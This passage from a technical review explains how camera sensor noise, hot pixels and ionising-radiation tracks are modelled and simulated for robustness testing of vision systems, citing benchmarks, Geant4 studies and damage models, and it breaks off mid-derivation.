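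| Noise in the training images | Exposure 100 times too short (dB) | Exposure 300 times too short (dB) |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian read noise | 39.47 | 31.80 |
| Shot noise added, as a Gaussian approximation | 40.44 | 32.26 |
| Shot noise with its true Poisson distribution | 41.26 | 33.68 |
| Heavy-tailed read noise | 41.64 | 34.56 |
| Colour bias added | 42.55 | 36.29 |
| Row noise added | 42.62 | 36.33 |
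| Quantisation added | 42.75 | 36.46 |
| Real noise, from pairs of dark and bright photographs | 42.76 | 36.48 |

The complete model did as well as real noise. In the darkest pictures, the common recipe of Gaussian shot and read noise left 2.6 times as much squared error. Adding colour bias brought the largest single gain and adding row noise brought almost none, although the gain from each component depends on what the model already contains. An object detector found 3.43 objects per picture after denoising with the complete model and 3.17 with the common recipe, compared with 4.23 in the well-exposed originals.

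This model has no fixed pattern, however. It treats all pixels as equally sensitive to light and, like the 2020 version, counts dark current as part of read noise. A hot pixel would therefore appear as a random outlier that changes position between frames. A tester can measure the fixed pattern by averaging many dark frames. Averaging 100 frames reduces random noise of 2 digital values to 0.2, while a hot pixel keeps its full brightness. The result is a map of the sensor's dark level, which a simulator can scale to the exposure time and add to every frame in the same place.

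### NavTrust's low-light noise

A noise model can lose its calibration when other researchers reuse it. In *NavTrust*, Jiang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2026) tested software agents that navigate buildings by following instructions or looking for an object. To simulate low light, they darkened the rendered pictures unevenly and added noise, citing Wei and colleagues for the model. They list shot noise, heavy-tailed read noise, row noise and quantisation, but not the colour bias. They do not describe using a particular camera's parameters or converting the pictures to RAW values, and they set the severity on a scale from 0 to 1. The form of the noise in NavTrust is therefore physically motivated, but its strength is not based on measurements.

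Low light with noise caused the steepest average fall in success among agents that rely on colour images alone, about 29% for NaVid and 31% for PSL. VLFM, which also uses depth, changed by a couple of points at most. On a real robot, the same corruption made one colour-only agent fail and an agent with depth take 50 steps instead of 25. These results identify agents that are vulnerable to dark, noisy images, but Jiang and colleagues did not compare them with results under Gaussian noise of matched strength, so it is unclear whether the extra detail in the noise model exposed anything new.

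### Noise before and after the camera's processing

The same noise can have different effects depending on whether a tester adds it before or after demosaicing. Suppose a hot pixel under a red filter reads 400 too high. Red pixels occupy every second column of every second row, and the simplest demosaicing method fills the gaps with the average of the nearest red pixels. The four direct neighbours therefore come out 200 too red and the four diagonal ones 100 too red. The result is a red patch three pixels wide, with 2.25 times the original squared error. An error of 400 added to one red value of the finished picture would affect only that pixel.

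Processing can also remove noise. A denoiser that compares each red pixel with the nearest other red pixels could delete the hot pixel before demosaicing spreads it. Shrinking a picture to a quarter of its width averages 16 pixels into one and cuts independent noise to a quarter. *Camera simulation for robot simulation* (2022) reports that, after processing and downsizing, the noise in a set of real images was less than half the smallest brightness step. Even the mildest Gaussian noise in ImageNet-C is about 40 times that limit. Noise added to the finished picture skips the processing that would have reduced it, so it can be much too strong.

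The choice of noise model can still matter after the camera has processed the image. Wei and colleagues repeated their denoising experiment on colour pictures, passing the noisy RAW data through white balance, colour correction and a measured tone curve. At an exposure 250 times too short, the complete model reached 22.95 dB, the common recipe 16.64 dB and real noise 23.15 dB. Their pipeline split the colours without demosaicing and didn't compress the pictures, so a phone's processing might narrow or widen the gap between the two models.

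The main practical obstacle is getting RAW data. Wei and colleagues note that their method doesn't suit security-camera footage or pictures from the internet, where only the processed version exists. A tester can try to reverse the processing, but compression and clipping destroy some of the information.

### RAW-Bench and sensor damage

*RAW-Adapter* (Cui, Yang and Harada, 2025) presents RAW-Bench, a corruption benchmark for RAW images. Its 17 corruptions cover lighting, weather, blur, camera faults and changes of sensor. They are applied to 4,259 photographs from a Nikon camera for object detection and 1,153 from an iPhone for segmentation, in which a network assigns a class to every pixel. The sensor noise combines Gaussian shot and read noise with quantisation. The sensor damage consists of black lines for failed rows and white dots for hot pixels, drawn with a model of laser spots.

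The table shows scores for networks that received demosaiced RAW data without further processing. On clean images they scored 87.7 for detection (mean average precision) and 57.6 for segmentation (mean overlap between predicted and true regions). The augmented training set included blur, Gaussian noise and random changes in brightness and colour.

| Test condition | Trained on clean images | Trained with augmentation | Trained on the same corruption |
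|---|---|---|---|
| Detection, sensor noise | 82.9 | 85.8 | 86.2 |
| Detection, sensor damage | 80.6 | 82.7 | 85.0 |
| Segmentation, sensor noise | 32.4 | 50.6 | 50.5 |
| Segmentation, sensor damage | 34.4 | 36.9 | 56.1 |

Segmentation got much worse under both faults, while detection lost only 5 to 7 points. Other corruptions lowered the detector's score more, to 38.0 under defocus and 17.5 under lens flare in low light.

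The effect of augmentation is more useful for comparing simple and physical noise. In segmentation, augmentation helped against sensor noise as much as training on that noise did, but against sensor damage it recovered only 2.5 of the 21.7 points that direct training recovered. In the three other designs Cui and colleagues tested, augmentation gave 86% to 98% of the benefit of direct training under noise and 26% to 37% under damage. This comparison resembles one half of the overlap score described in the previous section, and the results suggest that robustness to Gaussian noise transfers poorly to damaged sensors. However, the augmentation also contained blur and colour changes, and the black lines may account for much of the damage score. Cui and colleagues also did not measure the damage on a real sensor or match its strength to that of the noise.

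RAW-Bench also gives some indication of how processing affects damage. After training on damaged images, the smaller segmentation network scored 56.1 on RAW data and 50.1 on pictures from a conventional processing pipeline. For detection, the processed pictures scored half a point higher. These differences need caution because scores may vary by several points between training runs. The larger segmentation network scored 64.3 on damaged RAW images and only 60.1 on undamaged ones, and damage can't plausibly have improved the pictures. Cui and colleagues' main experiments put every corruption into the RAW data, so they don't directly compare corrupting RAW data with corrupting finished pictures.

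### The Natural Robustness Toolkit and VisionSIM

The Natural Robustness Toolkit (NRTK) is a Python library that offers simple and physics-based perturbations through a common interface. The simple ones use general image libraries such as scikit-image, OpenCV and Pillow to apply formulas to finished pictures. NRTK's *Sensor Noise and Resolution Effects Simulation Module* documents the physics-based option, for which a user supplies a picture, the ground distance that one pixel covers, and a description of the camera and its position. The camera description includes aperture, focal length, pixel spacing, exposure time, dark current, read noise, well capacity and bit depth.

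Parameters in physical units can still have unrealistic values. The module's sample code uses read noise of 25 electrons for a moderate effect, but its illustrated settings run from 500,000 to 10 million electrons. The default well capacity, the most charge a pixel can hold, is 100,000 electrons, so even the lowest illustrated read noise is five times that. The lowest illustrated dark current, 100 billion electrons per second, is more than a billion times the 78 measured for the real sensor in the first section. The developers may have wanted a visible effect in the sample pictures, but a tester who copies these numbers is choosing the noise strength by eye, as with Gaussian noise.

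NRTK's *Demonstrating Resolution and Noise Transformations* applies the simulator to a finished JPEG photograph from a drone. The developers didn't know the camera, so they estimated its parameters from the height of the people in the picture and an assumed altitude of 75 metres. They then varied the pixel size and bit depth, and scored a detector against its own 23 detections on the original. This score measures how much the detector's output changes, so a mistake it makes on both versions counts as correct.

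VisionSIM, the simulator by Jungerman and colleagues, starts earlier, with a three-dimensional scene in the graphics program Blender. It renders clean frames with the correct depth, motion and object labels. A separate layer then applies a sensor model, which for a conventional camera takes exposure, gain, well capacity and bit depth as inputs. A tester can render a scene once and replay it at ten noise levels, keeping everything except the sensor constant. The sensor layer also accepts existing footage, but this limits accuracy because the footage's white balance and tone curve are often unknown.

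Jungerman and colleagues checked VisionSIM's simulations of five kinds of sensor against real devices: event cameras, thermal cameras, two kinds of depth sensor and a single-photon camera. For an event camera, which records only changes in brightness, the simulated counts were within 1.5% of a real recording for positive events and 5.8% for negative ones. None of these checks measured the shot and read noise of a conventional camera, so a tester who uses VisionSIM to simulate that noise should still compare its output with flat fields and dark frames.

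### Listing the conditions a camera can meet

A simulator produces only the degradations a tester specifies, so engineers also need a way to choose them. In *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems*, Shahbeigi, Proma and colleagues (2025) propose a method for car cameras. They start from an existing list of 30 noise factors and sort the relevant ones into five groups: manufacturing differences, change over time, usage, environment, and interactions with the rest of the vehicle. They then give each factor a few states. For example, a lens scratch can be insignificant, tolerable or bad enough to impair detection.

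Engineers then list every feasible combination of states within a group. Usage has six factors and 144 possible combinations, of which 108 remain after engineers remove the contradictory ones. The five grids together have 252 rows. Each row sets the conditions for a safety requirement, such as that the detector must find pedestrians at a crossing 50 metres ahead. Combining the groups would produce about 81 million situations, and Shahbeigi and colleagues leave choosing the most important ones to future work.

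The division into groups is a drawback for sensor damage because no single grid combines high dark current (manufacturing), ageing electronics (change over time) and extreme temperature (environment). Hot pixels should be worst in an old sensor on a hot day. The list also omits radiation, which is reasonable for a car but not for a spacecraft. Shahbeigi and colleagues' position paper uses illustrative expert judgements, so it offers a procedure for building such a list but no evidence yet that the list catches more failures. States such as "high" also need a measured value before a simulator can use them.

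### Limits of a calibration

Noise parameters differ considerably between cameras. Wei and colleagues found different tail weights in each camera they measured. On a Nikon, a denoiser trained on real photographs from a Sony camera did about 1 dB worse than one trained with their calibrated model. The parameters also change with the camera's sensitivity setting, so Wei and colleagues calibrated several settings and fitted a line through the results.

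Training may not require noise parameters that exactly match the camera. Wei and colleagues used parameters from other cameras for a Fuji camera they had not calibrated and reached 38.33 dB, compared with 38.56 dB when training with real Fuji photographs. A network trained on a range of noise can tolerate some error in the parameters. A test that certifies one camera needs more accurate parameters, because a wrong gain or read noise shifts the light level at which the detector appears to fail.

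Temperature can outweigh all of these differences, since dark current rises exponentially with it. If dark current doubles every 7 °C, the sensor with 78 electrons per second at 21 °C would have about 5,000 at 63 °C, or 150 in a 0.03-second exposure. The random variation in that count is 12 electrons, which exceeds the shot noise of the dim pixel in the first section, whereas dark current was negligible at room temperature.

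As a sensor ages, its fixed pattern changes as well as the average. A map of hot pixels made before a spacecraft's launch lacks the ones that radiation creates afterwards. Operators can update the map with new dark frames during the mission, but a tester who needs the future pattern before launch has to predict it from irradiation data or by simulating the particles.

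## Radiation transport simulation, from particle to pixel

A particle simulation starts with the radiation outside the camera and ends with a digital value for every pixel. It models particle tracks well, but lasting damage to the sensor usually needs a separate model.

### Tracks, dose and displaced atoms

The electrons that make up a track stay in the pixels only until the next readout. According to *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones*, the resulting spots in phone video typically appear in one frame and disappear in the next.

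The shape of a track depends on the particle. *Simulation of ionizing radiation in cell phone camera image sensors* (Li, Pizzuto et al., 2023) simulates the images that a phone app called DECO collects from cosmic rays and natural radioactivity. Cosmic rays produce muons, heavier relatives of the electron, in the atmosphere, and fast muons leave long straight lines. Slow electrons change direction repeatedly in the silicon and leave curves. Round spots have several causes, including alpha particles and cosmic rays that hit the sensor at right angles.

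Radiation also leaves trapped charge and defects in the oxide layers that insulate parts of each pixel. The defects make it easier for heat to free electrons, so dark current rises with the total ionising dose. This dose is the energy that ionisation deposits per unit of mass, and engineers usually give it in krad, where 1 krad is 10 joules per kilogram. Goiffon's (2023) lecture, *Space and Nuclear Radiation Effects on CMOS Image Sensors*, includes a dark frame that turned grey after 100 krad.

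Subtracting a dark frame removes the brightness that dark current adds to an image, but not the noise. Goiffon gives the example of a pixel that holds up to 20,000 electrons, has a read noise of 8 electrons and is exposed for 0.1 seconds. A dark current of 10,000 electrons per second would add 1,000 electrons during the exposure. That is only 5% of the pixel's capacity, but the shot noise of those electrons would be 32 electrons, four times the read noise.

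A particle can also knock a silicon atom out of its place in the crystal. The resulting defect may release electrons fast enough to make one pixel hot. In some pixels the dark current switches at random between two or more levels, so the pixel blinks. A blinking pixel that is hardly visible in a raw dark frame can stand out after the average dark frame is subtracted, because the subtraction removes the steady pattern around it.

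| Effect | Cause | Appearance | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transient track | Electrons that a passing particle frees | Spot, line or curve | Usually one frame |
| Ionising dose | Defects and trapped charge in and beside oxide layers | Higher dark current over the whole sensor, some switching pixels | Persists |
| Displacement damage | Atoms out of place in the silicon | Hot pixels and switching pixels | Persists, but partly heals over weeks |

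The causes overlap more than the table suggests. Goiffon shows switching pixels after only 300 rad of X-rays, with jumps averaging 110 to 120 electrons per second. Gamma rays, which laboratories use to test for ionising dose, also displace atoms through the electrons they set in motion. ISAE-SUPAERO, a French aerospace school, reports that in modern sensors that resist ionising dose well, displacement can be the main damage from gamma rays up to at least 100 krad. A simulation that calculates only the ionising dose could therefore miss most of the hot pixels.

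### From the environment to the sensor

A transient track requires the following steps, although one Geant4 run often covers several of them.

| Step | Input | Output | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Data on the orbit, reactor or source | Number, type and energy of particles | Accuracy of the environment model |
| Shielding and camera | Drawings and materials | Volumes for particles to cross | Missing or simplified parts |
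| Transport | Particles and volumes | Particles that reach the sensor | Physics models, too few arrivals |
| Energy deposition | Arriving particles, sensor layers | Energy left in the silicon | Thickness of the sensitive layer |
| Charge creation | Deposited energy | Freed electrons | Small for a known energy |
| Drift and diffusion | Freed electrons, electric field | Electrons in each pixel | Field inside the sensor |
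| Addition to a scene | Electrons from particles and from light | Total charge in each pixel | Light level of the scene |
| Digitisation | Total charge | RAW values | Gain and undocumented processing |

Xiao, Hajdas and colleagues (2019), in *Simulations of radiation damage in spacecraft camera for ESA JUICE mission*, worked through the first steps for two small cameras on a European spacecraft bound for Jupiter's icy moons. They took electron and proton spectra from a model of Jupiter's radiation and released simulated particles from a sphere with a 5-metre radius around the camera. They converted the camera's engineering drawing into Geant4 volumes, including the lens, the image sensor and ten other chips.

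In the first design, the sensor absorbed 140 krad over the mission. Xiao and colleagues thickened the sides and bottom, added a shielding ring at the front, and changed the top cover and lens housing to titanium. The dose fell to about 40 krad, with a mass budget of only about 1 kg. Most of the particles that still reached the sensor were either electrons that had come through the shielding or X-rays that electrons emit as they slow down.

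Dose also varies within the camera. The first lens absorbed 5,111 krad, more than 100 times the sensor's 38.8 krad. The final phases around Ganymede accounted for 56% of the lens's dose but 37% of the sensor's, so a tester can't calculate the sensor's dose by scaling the lens's. All of these figures are predictions, and their accuracy is limited by the model of Jupiter's radiation.

Geant4 moves each particle in small steps. Krupa, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Differentiable Radiation Transport and Detector Simulation*, describe the rule. For a photon, the program draws a random number u between 0 and 1 and converts it into a distance to the next collision. It also calculates the distance to the next boundary between materials, and it moves the photon by the shorter of the two:

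$$L = \min(-\lambda \ln u,\; L_{\text{boundary}})$$

Here λ is the mean free path, the average distance that a photon of this energy travels in the material before it interacts.

Suppose the mean free path λ is 10 cm in an aluminium wall and the program draws u = 0.5. The photon would then travel 6.9 cm before its next collision. If the wall ends after 0.3 cm, the program moves the photon to the boundary and carries the remaining distance into the next material, rescaled for that material's mean free path. When a collision happens, the program draws its type and result at random and adds any new particles to the list. It repeats these steps until every particle has stopped or left the model.

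A complete simulation of a large building down to single pixels would waste almost all of its particles. Raine, Goiffon and colleagues (2013), in *Modeling Approach for the Prediction of Transient and Permanent Degradations*, faced this problem at OMEGA, a laser facility in Rochester, New York, where fusion experiments release about 10 trillion neutrons per shot. The hall is 80 metres long and the pixels are a few micrometres wide. Raine and colleagues simulated 100 million neutrons, which already required a high-performance computer. At 5 metres from the target, this gives about 32 direct neutrons per square centimetre. A sensor of 128 by 128 pixels, each 10 micrometres wide, would receive about one direct neutron every two runs.

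The calculation therefore has two stages. The first simulation recorded the energies and arrival times of neutrons and gamma rays on detectors several square centimetres in size. A second could then send particles with those energies into a small model of the pixels. The first simulation ignored charged particles to save time, which is reasonable for a large hall because even a 14 MeV proton travels only 1.1 mm in aluminium. The second must include them because they free the electrons that form a track.

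### Charge and its spread between pixels

Freeing one electron in silicon takes an average of about 3.6 electronvolts (eV) of deposited energy and leaves behind a positive gap called a hole. *Particle detection performance and Geant4 simulation with low-cost CMOS technology* (Bonnett Del Alamo, Helaconde and colleagues, 2024) used 3.6 eV per electron-hole pair, and Li and colleagues used 3.62 eV. The difference is too small to matter in a test of a vision system.

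A fast charged particle typically loses about 300 eV per micrometre of silicon, a standard textbook value, which frees roughly 80 electron-hole pairs. Li and colleagues modelled a sensitive layer 26.3 micrometres thick, in which a particle travelling straight through would free about 2,100 electrons. Bonnett Del Alamo and colleagues modelled a layer of 2 micrometres, in which the same particle would free only 160. Even that exceeds the 100 signal electrons of the dim pixel worked out in the first section.

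Li and colleagues compared their simulated energy deposits with the Bethe-Bloch formula, the standard equation for average energy loss, for particles between 10 keV and 100 GeV. Actual losses vary randomly around this average. The simulation and the formula agreed well for muons above about 10 MeV and electrons above about 1 MeV. At lower energies, scattering bent the particles' paths, but the calculation with the formula assumed straight lines. A tester can therefore estimate the charge from a fast cosmic ray by hand, but needs the full simulation for slow electrons.

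Allpix Squared takes the freed electrons and moves them through the sensor's electric field to the pixels. They also spread sideways at random on the way. In a uniform field, the width of this spread for electrons that start at the far side of the layer is approximately

$$\sigma \approx d\sqrt{\frac{2kT}{qV}}$$

where d is the thickness of the layer, V is the voltage across it, and kT/q is about 0.025 volts at room temperature. A higher voltage moves the electrons to the pixels faster, so they have less time to spread.

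For the 26.3-micrometre layer, the formula gives a spread of 2.6 micrometres at 5 volts, 1.2 at 25 volts and 0.6 at 100 volts. The pixels in the DECO simulation are 0.9 micrometres wide, so the same particle could leave a line several pixels wide or a narrow one, depending on the voltage. Li and colleagues had little information about the real field, so they assumed one that changes linearly with depth and tried these three voltages. The confidence of DECO's image-classification network that a simulated muon was a straight track increased with the voltage, so an unknown property of the sensor can change a vision system's output.

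### Adding a track to a picture

A simulator should add a particle's electrons to those from light and heat before it applies the well capacity and the gain. In the pixel equation from the first section, N_s + N_d becomes N_s + N_d + N_p, where N_p is the number of electrons the pixel collects from particles.

Suppose a particle adds 1,000 electrons to each of the two pixels from the first section. With the same gain and tone curve, the dim pixel rises from 41 to 121 in the finished photograph and the bright one from 175 to 204. A tester who added the dim pixel's increase of 80 levels to the bright pixel would saturate it. To calculate the correct increase, the tester needs to know how many electrons each pixel value represents, which a finished photograph doesn't record.

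Li and colleagues could use a simpler method because DECO takes its pictures with the lens covered. They converted the particle's charge to values from 0 to 255, applied demosaicing and white balance, and then added a random patch from a real dark image. The patches came from the same phone at the same sensitivity setting, so the background noise was real and Li and colleagues did not have to model its source.

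The simulation doubles each pixel's electron count and caps the result at 255, so a pixel saturates at 128 electrons. It omits lens-shading correction, which phones use to brighten the edges of a picture to compensate for the lens. On another phone, this correction changed the gain by a factor of about three across the image. Without it, a simulated track near the corner could be much too faint.

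### Permanent damage as a separate calculation

Geant4 can calculate how much energy goes into displacing atoms, but the resulting dark current depends on what happens afterwards. Over the following weeks, displaced atoms move, return to gaps in the crystal or form lasting defects. How many electrons each defect frees depends on its type, the temperature and the local electric field. Simulating dark current also requires the accumulated damage from every particle during a mission, whereas simulating the tracks in one image requires only the particles that arrive during that exposure.

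Engineers therefore usually stop the transport simulation at the displacement damage dose (the energy per gram that goes into displacing atoms) and use an analytical model for the rest. *Radiation Effect on Imagers for Space Applications* describes a similar division at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, which has one set of models for cumulative damage and a separate program for single-particle events.

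Raine and colleagues used an existing model with two empirical factors, ν and γ. If V is the volume of silicon in which a pixel collects charge and D is the displacement damage dose, the pixel's increase in dark current is

$$\Delta I = X_1 + \dots + X_N, \qquad N \sim \mathrm{Poisson}\!\left(\frac{VD}{\gamma}\right)$$

where N is the number of damage events in the pixel, and each X follows an exponential distribution with mean ν. At 23 °C and three weeks after irradiation, ν is 5,070 electrons per second and γ is 40,000 µm³·TeV/g.

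With an invented collecting volume of 100 cubic micrometres, chosen for convenience, and a dose of 400 TeV/g, which Raine and colleagues used in one of their tests, pixels average one damage event each. About 37% of pixels have no damage, while 2.3% gain more than 25,000 electrons per second, five times the average. Even the average increase adds 152 electrons in a 0.03-second exposure. Drawing an increase from this distribution for each pixel gives a simulated version of the hot-pixel map described in the previous section.

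The same formula could turn the JUICE calculation into a map of hot pixels. Xiao and colleagues recorded the particles that entered the sensor and ran them through a second simulation, which gave a displacement damage dose of 66 TeV/g. With the invented volume, 15% of pixels would have at least one damage event. But Raine and colleagues tested the factors on neutrons, which can each displace a cascade of atoms. Most particles reaching the JUICE sensor are electrons and X-rays, which may need different factors.

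The model also gives each pixel a constant dark current, so it doesn't reproduce blinking. A tester would have to add random switching, with the size and timing of the jumps taken from measurements.

### Comparisons with real sensors

Li and colleagues compared their simulation with more than 1,000 images from an HTC Wildfire phone. They simulated muons with the energies and angles expected at sea level and ran the resulting images through DECO's network. They kept the real and simulated images that the network classified as straight tracks with a probability above 50%, then compared the two sets' distributions of brightness, length and width.

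The simulation at 25 volts best matched track width and the brightness of each track's brightest pixel. The distribution of brightness over all pixels matched about as well at 100 volts. Some disagreement remained between brightness levels 100 and 150 out of 255. Li and colleagues suggest that their simplified electric field, their image processing, or the absence of particles other than muons could explain it.

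Li and colleagues chose the voltage to fit these images, so the match in width and peak brightness is weak evidence that the simulation would work for another phone. Phone sensors normally run on a few volts, so the 25-volt setting probably compensates for an error elsewhere, perhaps in the assumed field or thickness. The length and total brightness of the tracks are better tests because they depend little on the voltage. The simulation matched the images reasonably well on both, although total brightness also depends on the gain, which they had to estimate.

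Bonnett Del Alamo and colleagues had more control over their source of radiation. They removed the lens from an OV5647, a five-megapixel camera sold for the Raspberry Pi computer, and placed the sensor against a small source of strontium-90 or caesium-137 in a dark box. They took 1,000 half-second frames with each source and 1,000 without one. They then modelled the sensor's microlenses, colour filter, insulating layer and silicon in Geant4, and simulated the number of decays expected during each exposure.

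They subtracted each pixel's average background and discarded values less than five standard deviations above it. To remove the remaining noise, they kept only pixel values above 100 on the scale of 0 to 1,023. For comparisons of pixel clusters, they required each cluster to have at least four pixels and a peak value of at least 100. The table gives the reduced chi-square, which is close to 1 when the differences between simulation and measurement are about as large as the stated uncertainties.

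| Quantity | Strontium-90 | Caesium-137 |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel values | 0.55 | 0.82 |
| Number of pixels per cluster | 2.24 | 1.26 |
| Highest value per cluster | 2.10 | 1.96 |

The simulation matched the distribution of pixel values well but the clusters less well, possibly because Bonnett Del Alamo and colleagues converted the energy in each pixel directly into electrons without modelling sideways diffusion. They allowed a generous 20% uncertainty in the strength of the sources, which makes a low chi-square easier to achieve.

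The comparison covers only bright hits, because it cuts off pixel values at 100. If 4,300 electrons produce the maximum pixel value, as the paper assumes, a value of 100 corresponds to about 420 electrons. A fast particle that crosses the 2-micrometre layer at right angles would free only about 160, so the cut would remove it. Before the cut, the simulation of strontium-90 had about twice as many active pixels as the real data, 0.035% against 0.016%. The conversion may also be wrong, because the camera ran at an analogue gain of 8, at which far fewer than 4,300 electrons would normally produce the maximum value.

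As a further check, they moved the strontium source away from the sensor in 2 mm steps. The number of clusters fell roughly as the inverse square of the distance in both the simulation and the filtered data. But they had scaled each curve separately, so this confirms the trend with distance and not the absolute number of clusters.

Raine and colleagues tested permanent and transient effects separately. To test permanent damage, they exposed sensors to neutron beams in France and Belgium. One sensor received 400 TeV/g from 6 MeV neutrons, and another the same dose from a mixture of 3.5, 4 and 6 MeV neutrons. The model depends only on the dose, so it predicts the same distribution of dark current for both sensors, and the measurements agreed. The model also fitted measurements from a mixture of higher energies at 540 TeV/g.

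The predictions had to account for healing, because the factors apply three weeks after irradiation and some sensors were measured after four or seven weeks, when their dark current had fallen further. With a published correction for the delay, the predicted curves followed the measured ones closely. Without it, the error grew with the waiting time. A simulated map of hot pixels therefore has to account for the time since irradiation as well as the dose.

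To study transient effects at OMEGA, Raine and colleagues used a second Geant4 simulation to calculate the energy that the radiation pulse deposited in each pixel. They report that the resulting distribution of disturbed pixels agreed with experimental data. Because they approximated collected charge by deposited energy, the comparison supports the predicted number and strength of disturbances more than the exact shapes of tracks. A tester who wants to know whether a detector mistakes a track for an object would also need to check the shapes.

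### Cost and shortcuts

Most gamma rays pass through a sensor without being detected. In *Multimodal learning enables instant ionizing radiation alerts on unmodified mobile phones*, a simulation of 10 million photons produced only 311 hits. At that rate, a test set of 1,000 images with 311 hits each would need 10 billion photons. Running a new simulation for every image is rarely practical, so testers look for ways to reuse simulation results.

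One solution is to build a library of particle tracks, as Wilkins, Allen and colleagues (2022) did in *Reducing the background in X-ray imaging detectors via machine learning* for an instrument on the planned Athena X-ray telescope. They used Geant4 to follow individual cosmic-ray protons through a model of the spacecraft and stored the energy that each proton and all its secondary particles left in the pixels. To make a frame, they combined a random number of these events, drawn from a Poisson distribution with an average of one, with a similar number of X-rays.

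This let Wilkins and colleagues train each of two networks on a million small images without running a new transport simulation for every image. Storing a proton together with its secondaries also keeps their marks grouped, whereas scattering independent tracks over the picture would lose that grouping. They tested the networks on simulated events that were not in the training data. Anyone who trains a vision system on a track library should also test it on unseen events, since the system may have memorised individual tracks.

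A library is only valid for the spacecraft, sensor and particle spectrum used to generate it. This library also leaves out diffusion, so every simulated X-ray affects exactly one pixel, whereas the charge from a real X-ray can spread over several. A tester could correct this by storing where in the silicon the energy was deposited and simulating diffusion separately for each sensor.

Parametric streaks are faster still because they need no particle transport. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Mock Observations for the CSST Mission*, describe a generator for a planet-hunting camera on the China Space Station Telescope. It calculates the expected number of cosmic rays as

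$$N = tAR$$

where t is the exposure time, A is the area of the sensor and R is the particle rate, about one per second per square centimetre. A 3,000-second exposure on one square centimetre would have about 3,000 streaks, while only one in 33 video frames of 0.03 seconds would have any.

The generator gives each streak a random length, width, charge and direction. By default, it draws the streak with a smooth profile and adds some irregularity. Users can instead choose tracks from templates based on real images or a physical simulation. The default method is therefore closer to a hand-made imitation than to a physical simulation, although measurements from the Hubble Space Telescope inform the particle rate and energies.

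Realistic averages don't guarantee realistic individual streaks. Zhu and colleagues cite an average charge of about 2,700 electrons and an average path of about 200 micrometres, which gives 13.5 electrons per micrometre, about a sixth of the round figure of 80. The two averages may come from different measurements or definitions, but a generator that draws length and charge independently could produce many long streaks that are much too faint. A vision system might then be unaffected by the simulated streaks but still fail on real ones.

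Differentiable simulation reduces the number of runs needed to choose a good design. An engineer can find out how a thicker shield affects the dose by running the simulation twice and comparing the results, but doing this for dozens of parameters takes dozens of runs. A differentiable program calculates how the result changes with every parameter in a single run.

Boundaries between materials make this difficult. If a particle meets a wall at an angle β from the perpendicular, moving the wall by a small distance changes the particle's path length by that distance divided by cos β. At 89 degrees, a shift of 1 micrometre changes the path length by 57 micrometres. Krupa and colleagues found that the few percent of tracks that crossed boundaries backwards accounted for more than 99% of the total squared derivative. They left the simulated particles unchanged but ignored the derivatives from these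 crossings and from very shallow ones.

Krupa and colleagues tested the method on a calorimeter, a block of 50 lead and liquid-argon layers that measures a particle's energy. The correction made the derivatives stable but underestimated the peak effect of lead thickness by about 25%. Even so, 50 attempts to recover a known design gave a thickness of 2.307 ± 0.007 mm, close to the true value of 2.3 mm. The method covers electrons and photons in flat layers. Simulating a camera exposed to Jupiter's electrons would require more complicated geometry, and simulating one in a proton or neutron environment would also require nuclear reactions, which the method does not yet include.

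## Why noise of equal strength can have unequal effects

Mean squared pixel error is a common way to match the strength of two degradations. It averages the squared changes in an image, regardless of how they are distributed. A thousand pixels each off by 1 add as much error as a single pixel off by about 32, but a vision system may respond very differently to the two.

### An equal-energy example

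The following arithmetic is illustrative. Take a sensor of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, each 5 micrometres wide, with an area of 0.25 square centimetres. If 1,000 particles per square centimetre arrive every second, a 0.1-second exposure contains 25 tracks. Suppose each track crosses 10 pixels and leaves 400 electrons in each, which is about what a fast particle frees in 5 micrometres of silicon. The mean squared disturbance is then

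$$\frac{25 \times 10 \times 400^2}{1{,}000{,}000} = 40 \text{ electrons}^2 \text{ per pixel}$$

Gaussian noise of equal energy has a standard deviation of √40, or about 6.3 electrons, and changes every pixel slightly. The tracks leave 99.975% of the pixels unchanged and raise the other 250 by 400 electrons each, 63 times the standard deviation of the Gaussian noise.

This difference is serious for a star tracker, the camera a spacecraft uses to work out its orientation from the stars, because most of its picture is black. Suppose the electronics add noise of 5 electrons, and the software treats anything more than 50 electrons above the background as a possible star. The extra Gaussian noise raises the total noise to 8.1 electrons, which produces a false star in about one frame in 3,500, whereas the tracks produce about 25 false stars in every frame.

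Mueller, Sánchez-Sánchez and colleagues (2016), in *Optimal Orderings of k-subsets for Star Identification*, describe how false stars slow the tracker. A widely used method picks three bright spots and compares the distances between them with a star catalogue, so a query succeeds only if all three spots are stars. With 10 stars and 25 tracks, there are 6,545 possible triplets, of which 120 contain only stars. A search in random order would need about 54 queries on average, compared with one if there were no tracks. A program that tried every triplet containing the first spot before moving on would waste 561 queries if that spot were a track. Mueller and colleagues warn that a spacecraft that can't find its orientation promptly may lose its mission.

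Wrong identifications should be rarer than slow ones, because the software checks each match against more stars. The algorithm in *Non-dimensional Star-Identification* (Leake, Arnas and Mortari, 2020) requires two additional stars to fit the match. But Leake and colleagues tested it with at most five false stars per image, a fifth of the number in this example. Software can also reject long streaks by their shape, though some particles leave compact spots.

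The particle rate in the example is a thousand times the peak cosmic-ray rate that Zhu and colleagues used for their space telescope. At their rate, only one frame in 40 would contain a track. Gaussian noise with the same average energy over all frames would have a standard deviation of 0.2 electrons, too small to have a detectable effect in any test.

In a bright daylight scene, neither disturbance should matter much. If each pixel collects 10,000 electrons, shot noise is 100 electrons, and adding the Gaussian noise raises the total to 100.2. A track brightens its pixels by 4%, or four times the shot noise, but shot noise alone brightens about 30 pixels by at least that much in every frame. A filter that summed ten pixels along the right line could still find the track, but the brightness of leaves, bricks and road markings usually varies by much more than 4%.

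### The first-order argument

A network's loss L is a number that measures how wrong its output is. The gradient g lists how much the loss changes when each pixel gets slightly brighter. For a small disturbance n added to an image x,

$$L(x+n) - L(x) \approx g^{\mathsf T} n = g_1 n_1 + \dots + g_N n_N$$

Suppose the noise averages zero and has covariance S, a table with the variance of each pixel on its diagonal and the covariances between pixels elsewhere. The average change in loss is then zero to this order, and its variance is

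$$\mathrm{Var}(g^{\mathsf T} n) = \mathrm{E}[g^{\mathsf T} n\, n^{\mathsf T} g] = g^{\mathsf T} S g$$

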